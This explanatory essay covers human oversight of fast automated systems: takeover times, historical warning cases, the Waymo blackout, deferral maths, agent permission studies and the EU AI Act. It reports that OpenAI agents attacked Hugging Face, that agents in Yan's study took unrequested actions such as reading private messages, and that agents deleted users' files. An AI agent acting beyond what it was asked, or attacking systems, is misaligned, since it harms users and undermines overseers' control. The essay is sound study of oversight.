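The average attack rate could stay the same whether participants ignored the advice, followed it completely, or did something in between. Suppose participants deciding alone would attack in 60 of 100 difficult scenarios. If the AI recommended attacking in 60 scenarios and they followed its advice every time, they would still attack in 60, but the AI would have chosen which ones.

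Participants felt less responsible for their decisions with the AI than without it. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 69 with the AI and 75 without it. The average was also slightly lower when they had 4 seconds to decide than when they had 15 (71 against 73), and the drop was larger in the difficult scenarios. People who feel less responsible may take less care over whom their decision could harm, but a rating given afterwards can't show whether they did. To find out, researchers could give different people the same difficult scenario with opposite recommendations. If the recommendation changed more decisions at 4 seconds than at 15, time pressure would have made people leave more of the weighing of options to the AI.

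## Can people correct fast automated systems in time?

In the experiments on AI advice, nothing happened until the person answered. A driverless car or a missile battery in automatic mode doesn't wait for an answer, so a person who thinks it is making a mistake has to intervene while there is still time. That requires:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until nobody can prevent or undo the harm

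The time a person has to correct a system is usually shorter than the time until the harm happens. Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) sounds an alarm because a stationary lorry is blocking the lane 140 metres ahead. Without braking, it will hit the lorry in 4.7 seconds. But if hard braking slows the car by 7 metres a second every second, it needs 64 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within the first 76 metres, or about 2.5 seconds. A driver who starts braking after three seconds is too late to prevent the crash.

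With software, noticing the problem can be the slowest step in correcting it. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI identified them as the likely source only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

### How long drivers need to take over

Researchers have measured much of the delay before people take over from cars that drive themselves part of the time. *Takeover time* runs from the alarm, or from the event that makes the driver's help necessary, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to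 19.79 seconds.

Their statistical model also estimates takeover times for an urgent situation like the one with the lorry, with an audible alarm and no other traffic to consider:

| What the driver was doing | Estimated average takeover time (seconds) | Result in the lorry example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that needed the eyes | 1.95 | Stops 17 metres short |
| Looking at a fixed screen | 2.15 | Stops 11 metres short |
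| Looking at a handheld device | 2.71 | Hits the lorry at about 32 km/h |

The risk is higher than an average of 2.15 seconds suggests, because crashes happen to the slowest drivers. If individual times typically varied by 0.8 seconds around that average, more than a quarter of drivers would brake too late. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread, so a distracting task probably makes the slowest drivers even slower.

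Real drivers might take longer than these figures suggest. Most of the studies tested each person more than once, and people were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. A driver in a real emergency may never have done it before. The averages also left out people who didn't react at all. On the other hand, nearly all the studies used driving simulators, where people may feel less need to hurry.

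Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, so the overall average isn't a limit on how fast people can respond. In one experiment, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds. In another, they took 19.8 seconds to respond with a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seats before they take control.

A balanced decision includes checking the mirrors, since braking hard for the lorry could cause the car behind to crash. Several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues discuss found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A short takeover time can mean that the driver failed to consider something important. Earlier reviews suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds and that ten is probably enough, but Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a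 safe time based on averages. They would rather carmakers improve the sensors, so that the alarm comes earlier, than try to make drivers respond faster.

### The hardest cases, with the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a more general problem in *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated the tasks they could specify and left the rest to operators. Operators then had to handle abnormal situations, which are the hardest, while the machine did the routine work that would have kept them in practice. She notes that an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automated process may have become inexperienced.

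The operator also knows less about what is happening at that moment. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. Similarly, a driver who looks up from a film sees the lorry but doesn't know whether a motorcycle has been in the next lane for the last minute.

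Watching the machine more closely is a poor solution because people can't keep it up. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a valve is slowly clogging, the controller keeps opening it wider and the flow looks normal. The operator sees a problem only when the valve is fully open and the flow drops, and by then it is no longer easy to fix.

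Even an attentive operator may not be able to check the machine's decisions. A company often installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and considers more factors. The operator then can't follow each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

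She recommends different arrangements for different speeds of failure. When a process can keep running safely for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is wrong and shut it down. Operators who have rehearsed their responses on a realistic simulator may be able to handle somewhat faster failures. If a failure does its damage within a few seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the damage would be unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the plant. Training is most important for the most reliable systems, because their operators get the least practice, but no simulator can prepare people for a fault that nobody has thought of.

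Her paper supports these claims with examples and earlier research but does not test them. Some of the driving data fit them. In Zhang and colleagues' model, with drivers' other activities held constant, drivers who had to monitor the road took over in 1.62 seconds, and drivers whose system did the monitoring took 2.15 seconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels 16 metres in the extra 0.53 seconds, a delay that would matter little in a power station.

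### Four decisions about a machine's warning

Official inquiries and histories describe several cases in which people had seconds or minutes to decide whether to act on what a machine reported.

| Case | Time available | What the equipment showed | What people knew besides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile alarm, 1983 | Minutes | One American missile launch, then four more | A real attack would probably be much larger, and the warning system was new | The duty officer treated it as a false alarm and was right |
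| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Under four minutes | An aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code | The ship was in a gun battle, and the aircraft didn't answer warnings | The crew shot down an airliner and 290 people died |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Under 45 seconds | An instruction to one aircraft to climb and the other to descend | A controller had told the first crew to descend | Both aircraft descended and collided, and 71 people died |
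| Patriot and British Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | A missile attacking the battery's radar | Very little, because the battery had no link to the wider network | The crew shot down a friendly aircraft and two people died |

Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when its satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. His job was to pass such warnings to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, since an American missile took about half an hour to arrive. Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. He treated the report as a false alarm and waited for other evidence. Ground radar detected no missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches. Petrov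 later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even.

The crew of the *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, had better data than Petrov but misread them. On 3 July 1988, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both military and civilian aircraft. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But one sailor reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably picked up from another aircraft on the ground, and others reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat. The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread their screens.

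The captain of a nearby frigate had also been following the aircraft and recalled seeing it climb. He rightly doubted the decision but didn't challenge it, because he assumed that the crew of the *Vincennes*, with their more advanced Aegis combat system, must know something he didn't.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after the Russian crew followed an air traffic controller's wrong instruction instead of the correct automated one. The aircraft had been approaching each other at the same height. About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on board instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. Both crews descended, and the controller repeated his instruction to the Russian crew without knowing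 what the system had advised.

The German investigators found that the controller was working alone at two workstations, that maintenance had disabled part of his warning system, and that his main telephone line was out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe had noticed the danger but couldn't reach him. The rules were also unclear on whether pilots should obey the controller or the collision-avoidance system. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since clarified that crews must follow the system, so a pilot no longer has to settle that question in half a minute.

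The Patriot is an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew shot it down. The aircraft had not responded to the battery's electronic identification request, probably because its equipment had failed. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the system would have reclassified it. But if it had been a missile, the crew could have died if they had waited. Ten days later, the system mistook the track of an American F/A-18 for that of a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles shot the aircraft down, killing the pilot.

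A later report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised how much the Patriot's operators had learned to trust its software. It noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would give about four false warnings and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be false. Operators who knew only that the system identified 99.99% of friendly sorties correctly would trust its warnings far too much.

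### When doubting the machine helped

Petrov could compare the satellite warning with ground radar and his own beliefs about how an American attack would begin. The sunlight that caused the satellites' error couldn't affect either one. The Patriot crew had almost nothing to compare with the system's classification. A second source helps only if it is reliable on the point in question. The Russian pilots had one in the controller, but the controller's instruction was based on incomplete information and came with no warning that it conflicted with the automated one.

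He also had a specific reason to doubt the report, since an attack with five missiles made little sense. The *Vincennes* crew had a plausible reason to believe the opposite of what their equipment showed, because they were already under fire and Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship in the Gulf the year before. General caution about machines wouldn't have helped them, because they mistakenly believed one another's reports when the recorded data were correct.

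Petrov could also wait. A few minutes' delay would have left Soviet leaders with less time to respond to a real attack, but still some, and meanwhile the radar might have shown whether the attack was real. The pilots at Überlingen couldn't wait, because doing nothing would have kept them on course for a collision. The Patriot crew would have risked their own lives by holding fire. Waiting is useful when new evidence will arrive before the harm becomes irreversible.

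These cases can't show how often people improve on automated warnings, because they are famous for their results. Cases in which an officer correctly believed an alarm, or pilots obeyed a collision warning and landed safely, get much less attention. Petrov's reasons also come largely from interviews he gave years later, and his superiors might have questioned the alarm even if he had passed it on. The bail research by Angelova and colleagues is better evidence because it covered judges' overrides of the algorithm whether they turned out well or badly, and most of those judges did worse than the algorithm. Overruling a machine may still be wise in a situation like Petrov's, but his success is no reason to expect that people who overrule machines in other situations will be right.

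### When hundreds of cars ask for help at once

In all four historical cases, each crew or officer had one warning to consider. But a few people may supervise hundreds of machines, which works only if the machines don't all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's driverless taxis, whose crash rates compare well with those of human drivers, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they may also send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. This is a form of *deferral*, in which a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Waymo introduced the check as a precaution in its early days. In one day, the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many confirmation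 requests that a backlog formed.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply. Over the whole period, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. This is a count of stops rather than cars, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority both describe more than 1,500 stalled taxis. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

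A small increase in requests can cause long delays if it pushes the total above what the staff can handle. Suppose 20 employees each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting and the last one waits five minutes for its answer. The actual figures for that evening aren't public, but KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country.

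A car at a dark intersection can sensibly stop for a few seconds to ask for help and avoid a crash. If it stops for several minutes, it may still protect its passengers, but it delays everybody behind it. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and that others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waiting helped Petrov because more evidence could arrive in the meantime, but in these cases the delay itself did harm.

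The full effect of the cars is uncertain. SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate from the effects of the power cut, and says its records probably miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down. First responders recorded moving at least four of the cars themselves, while Waymo knew of only two. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo's representatives declined at a March 2026 hearing to say how long the cars had blocked traffic.

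The people supervising the whole fleet were also too slow. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m., almost an hour after the surge began, but the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. Cancelling rides didn't clear cars that were already stuck. Waymo has since added an automatic alert for a sudden rise in help requests, which should let staff notice a surge sooner. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests.

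If the cars request confirmation less often, safety depends more on their own judgement at dark intersections. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but they include some made after a person had confirmed that it was safe, so they don't show how well the cars would do without that check. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that companies should instead have backup remote operators for catastrophic failures. In the example above, six more employees would have kept up with the requests. But people who work only in rare emergencies would get little practice, as Bainbridge warned, and they couldn't help if an earthquake cut their communications with the cars.

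## How should a decision be divided between person and machine?

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's taxis kept sending requests for confirmation even when an answer took minutes to arrive. A good rule for when a machine should defer to a person must account for the harm done by waiting as well as the errors the person might prevent.

The *expected loss* of a decision is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm the error would do. A machine should pass a case to a person when

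machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of the delay

Suppose an error costs 100 points. The machine answers at once and is wrong in 8% of cases, so its expected loss is 8 points. A person is wrong in 5% of cases but takes 60 seconds.

| Case | Cost of delay per second | Loss if the machine decides | Loss if the person decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and urgent | 0.2 | 8 | 5 + 12 = 17 | Machine |
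| Typical and less urgent | 0.02 | 8 | 5 + 1.2 = 6.2 | Person |
| Difficult and urgent (the machine errs 30% of the time) | 0.2 | 30 | 5 + 12 = 17 | Person |

In a typical case, the person's greater accuracy adds 3 points, so waiting a minute is worthwhile only if each second of delay loses less than 0.05 points. The last row assumes that the person errs in 5% of difficult cases too. Her error rate in those cases would probably be higher, but she would remain the better choice until it reached 18%.

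Sorting cases in this way can do better than giving them all to the person or all to the machine. Suppose 10 of every 100 urgent cases are difficult, and the machine errs in 30% of those and about 5.6% of the rest, or 8% overall. The average loss is 8 points if the machine decides every case and 17 if the person does. It falls to 6.7 if the machine passes only the 10 difficult cases to the person.

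*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how a system can use samples of an expert's decisions to learn both to make predictions and to choose which cases to hand over. The standard rule in this research, also set out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the system to be right. This rule doesn't account for delay, so in the typical urgent case above it would add 12 points of delay to save 3 points of error.

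*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) includes a penalty for each consultation, so asking an expert is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty. In an emergency, that penalty includes the harm done by waiting. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) also penalizes deferral, and suggests a lower penalty in critical care, where caution matters more, than in chronic care. That penalty reflects the burden of relying on human experts. Waiting usually does more harm in critical care, so a hospital would have to count both that harm and the burden on experts.

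The delay also includes any time before the person starts. In the difficult urgent case, deferring to the person stops being worthwhile when the total delay passes 125 seconds. If the person needs 60 seconds to decide but is busy for more than 65 seconds first, the machine should decide, even though it will be wrong 30% of the time.

### When the machine's confidence is wrong

The rule works only if the machine's estimate of its own error rate is about right. Suppose it estimates a 2% chance of error in the difficult urgent case when the true figure is 30%. It keeps the case and loses 30 points on average, although deferring would have lost 17, and the person never learns that there was a decision to make. The chatbots that underestimated the urgency of psychiatric emergencies expressed high confidence every time, so under this rule they would probably have kept all of those cases. If the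 machine instead estimates 30% when the true figure is 2%, it defers unnecessarily, which raises the expected loss from 2 points to 17 and lengthens the queue for everybody else.

An estimate that is right on average can still mislead. Suppose the machine reports an 8% chance of error for every patient, but is wrong for 4% of younger patients and 24% of older ones, who make up a fifth of all patients. At 0.2 points a second, only the older patients should go to a person, but the rule would send nobody.

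In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used an LLM to sort software tools by what they can do, so that people could ban an AI agent from a whole category of actions, such as deleting things. In a simulation of such bans, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, and raised the rate of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of 120 tools had a confidence score low enough for referral, so most of the mistakes were never referred to the user.

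Developers therefore need a check that doesn't depend on the machine's confidence. They can have people review a random sample of the cases the machine decided itself, which shows how often it is wrong when its confidence is high. They can also set fixed rules for handing cases to a person, such as sending a patient to a doctor whenever a measurement falls outside the range in the training data.

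The estimate of the person's error rate can also be wrong, because people get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. That is 11 more false alarms for every 100 healthy women, though these figures don't measure missed cancers. In the less urgent case in the table, if the person's error rate rises from 5% to 12%, her expected loss becomes 13.2 points against the machine's 8, so the machine should stop deferring to her.

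To allow for this, Mou and colleagues trained a system to adjust how it defers to a person based on whether her recent answers were right. It did better than systems that ignored such changes, but only with simulated experts. It also receives the person's results only on cases it has passed to her, so if it stops passing cases to a tired radiologist, it may be slow to detect that she has recovered.

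### Judgement before, during and after

People can contribute their judgement without deciding each case as it arises. Beforehand, they can set rules, weights and limits, as Green and Mehr did for heart patients, but they can't foresee every case. During the decision, a doctor who knows the facts of the case can approve or refuse a particular action, but only if she has time. Afterwards, she can review what the machine did without delaying it, and reverse its mistakes if the harm isn't yet permanent.

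Letting a person reverse the machine's decision can prevent more harm than requiring her to approve it first. Suppose the machine acts at once in the typical urgent case and a person checks the result a minute later. She catches 6 of every 8 errors, and undoing an error limits the harm to 10 points instead of 100. The expected loss is then 0.06 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.6 points, compared with 8 if nobody checks and 17 if the machine waits for her. This leaves out the time she spends and any right decisions she reverses by mistake. If nothing can be undone, her review comes too late for that case, although it may help to prevent the next error.

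### What people approve when an agent asks

Yan compared rules set beforehand with approval during a task, in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day of 18 scripted actions. Eleven of these actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were needed to carry out the person's requests. The other 7, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the requests.

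One group approved or refused every action. Another decided only on actions that a model had flagged, which included all 7 unrequested actions. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Group | People | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
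|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Decided on actions a model had flagged | 44 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Wrote rules in advance | 35 | 148 of 245 (60%) |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the action came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

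Choosing "ask" explains why the rules gave so little protection, but not why this group did worse than people who had no rules. When the agent asked them about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. If they had approved only 40%, like the first group, about 39% of the unrequested actions would have gone ahead overall, almost the same as in the first group. Perhaps having written rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment can't show whether that is the reason.

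An unrequested action can be welcome. In the first group, 30 of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have thought it was a good idea. Excluding that call, the group let through 32% of the unrequested actions. The people also had no real money or messages at stake, so they may have taken less care than they would at home.

Nobody told the participants to hurry, but those who approved every action spent only 142 seconds on approvals, or about 8 seconds on each. Writing rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but it did not reliably save time over the day once Yan included the time spent writing them. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much they had blocked.

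People could sometimes have written a decisive rule easily. Every action involving private information was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with any task. But 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", which was reasonable because they didn't know what the agent would try to do. Yan suggests that software could help by showing examples of what each rule would cover and proposing narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person.

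### Approval at work

People who use agents at work describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Of those 107, 50.5% said they set limits before the agent starts, 69.2% interrupt or redirect it while it works, and 52.3% check the result afterwards. Many do more than one of these. But 40.2% also said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

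Much of this variation is sensible, since about three quarters said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra permissions on the computer, where a mistake would do more harm. But 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approve requests by default. One interviewee who had to deliver work within three hours said, "I'm not going to read anything."

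Checking less can be reasonable when time is short, but a tight deadline is no reason to stop checking the riskiest requests, because it doesn't make a deleted file less serious. Salerno and colleagues also warn that approvals given in a hurry are poor evidence of what people want. A system that learns from them may turn a hasty approval into a permanent rule. According to a figure they cite, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of its requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the requests may be harmless.

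These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) instead analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 158 of which described confirmed harm. Weak human review contributed to the misuse in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent asked but its request didn't show what the command would do. Some reports belonged to both groups.

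One user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Other users were asked to approve a command that looked routine but ran a script whose contents they couldn't see, so reading more carefully would not have helped them.

Checking afterwards often came too late. In the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40% of cases, and the damage was easy to repair in only 31%. People are more likely to publicise dramatic losses, so these figures don't show how often agents damage files or how often a typical loss is permanent.

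### Ways to buy time

Before hurrying, whoever is making the decision should ask what will get worse if nobody acts, and when. A manager may have chosen the deadline for convenience, and even a real deadline may apply to only part of the decision. The young man with suspected meningitis needs antibiotics at once, but deciding who gets the intensive care bed can wait while he receives them in the emergency room.

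Treating him in the emergency room is a *holding action*, a temporary step that limits the harm of waiting and leaves the main choice open. A holding action can change who should decide. In the typical urgent case, waiting a minute for the person adds 12 points of loss, so the machine acts. Suppose a holding action adds 1 point but lowers the rate of loss during the wait from 0.2 to 0.02 points a second. The person's total loss is then 1 + 5 + 1.2 = 7.2 points, which is less than the machine's 8.

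Zhong and colleagues built a file system on this principle. The agent works normally, but the system keeps the agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. The user can therefore review a whole session's changes at once, while they are still reversible. Nobody can undo a leaked secret, so the system asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. In tests on 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before and the user had fewer decisions to make.

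Somebody also has to choose a *safe default*, the action the system takes if nobody answers in time. Refusing is a sensible default when an agent is about to delete the only copy of a file. For actions that are easy to undo, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. Choosing the default involves judging in advance which error is worse. Stopping isn't always safe, as the stationary taxis in San Francisco showed.

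Stock exchanges pause trading for similar reasons. A *circuit breaker* stops trading for a fixed time when prices fall by a set amount, which gives people time to find out what is happening. In the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the price of a heavily traded contract based on the S&P 500 share index fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The American regulators' report on the crash found that selling pressure eased during the pause and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

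The five-second pause was hardly long enough for a person to investigate anything. It may have helped mainly by interrupting a chain of automatic sales and letting new buyers place orders, and prices might have recovered without it. Individual shares had no equivalent market-wide pause, and some briefly sold for a cent. People reversed some of the damage afterwards, when exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

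Later evidence is mixed. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On two of the first four trading days, the market reached both limits, hitting the second within minutes of reopening. The regulator then suspended the scheme. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical study by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, shows how this could happen. As prices approach the limit, traders who fear being unable to sell rush to sell first, which makes the halt more likely.

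The American version, which pauses trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 7%, stopped the market on four days in March 2020. The next limit, at 13%, was never reached. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although its members included the exchanges that run the system. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which design is best, but a pause meant to give people time seems less likely to rush them if the next limit is far enough away.

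### What the law asks of a human overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs that something is wrong and interpret its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's decisions, and stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

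The Act's list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients, but it doesn't cover military systems such as the Patriot. The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

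Under Article 14, oversight should suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but the article sets no minimum time for an overseer to respond. A stop button could meet this description and still be useless if the harm happens in two seconds. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly that such rules list what overseers must do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Long use of automation may also weaken the skills an overseer needs, as Bainbridge warned. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, teaching them to recognise fatigue, and designing software that makes people pause at important moments. Their position paper draws on earlier research, so it doesn't show how well these measures would work.

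Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. He also argues that the policies can do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can defend its use of a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who approves the algorithm's decisions, and can blame that official if something goes wrong.

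Suppose a city buys a program that wrongly flags 20 of every 100 benefit claims as fraudulent. A clerk has 30 seconds to review each claim and corrects 5 of the 20 mistakes. The city can truthfully say that a person reviews every case, but 15 honest claimants still lose their money. Without the clerk, the city might have had to admit that the program wasn't good enough to use.

Green would make the agency justify using the algorithm, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. This is a strong objection to rules that require only a person's presence, but it is weaker against Article 14, because that article requires that people can oversee the system *effectively* and the Act separately requires accuracy and risk management. Much will depend on what regulators accept as proof of effective oversight. They could ask a hospital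 to insert known errors into a triage system's output during a normal shift and measure how many the staff catch in time. A hospital that can't show that its staff catch such errors in time has no good reason to count them as a safeguard.

### Why a person should still be responsible

If a machine is more accurate than the people who supervise it, requiring them to make every decision can lead to more deaths. Suppose a triage program misjudges 3 of every 100 patients and a nurse misjudges 5. Requiring the nurse to decide alone would cause two more errors for every 100 patients. But a person can be responsible for a machine's decisions without making each one. A hospital could appoint a doctor to approve how much weight the program gives to different errors, decide when it should hand a case to a person, review a sample of its cases and withdraw it if it gets worse.

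Accuracy doesn't show which errors matter most. Suppose a program makes 3 errors, all missed emergencies, while a nurse makes 5, missing 1 emergency and rating 4 patients as too urgent. If a missed emergency carries a penalty of 100 points and an overly urgent rating carries 10, the program's penalties total 300 points and the nurse's total 140, although the program is right more often. Somebody has to choose these penalties, defend them to patients and change them if they turn out to be unfair.

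The program's accuracy is also known only for the kinds of cases it was tested on. If a new disease arrives or the hospital changes its equipment, the 3% may no longer hold, and a doctor with a duty to watch for such changes is more likely than the program to notice. Patients also need somebody who can explain a mistake and put it right. A hospital can pay compensation and a doctor can lose a licence, but such penalties have no effect on a program.

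It is fair to hold people responsible for a decision only if they had enough control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent. A nurse with four seconds to veto a machine's triage decision would be in that position. She could be held responsible for ignoring an obvious mistake, but the managers who set the time limit should be responsible for mistakes she had no time to find.
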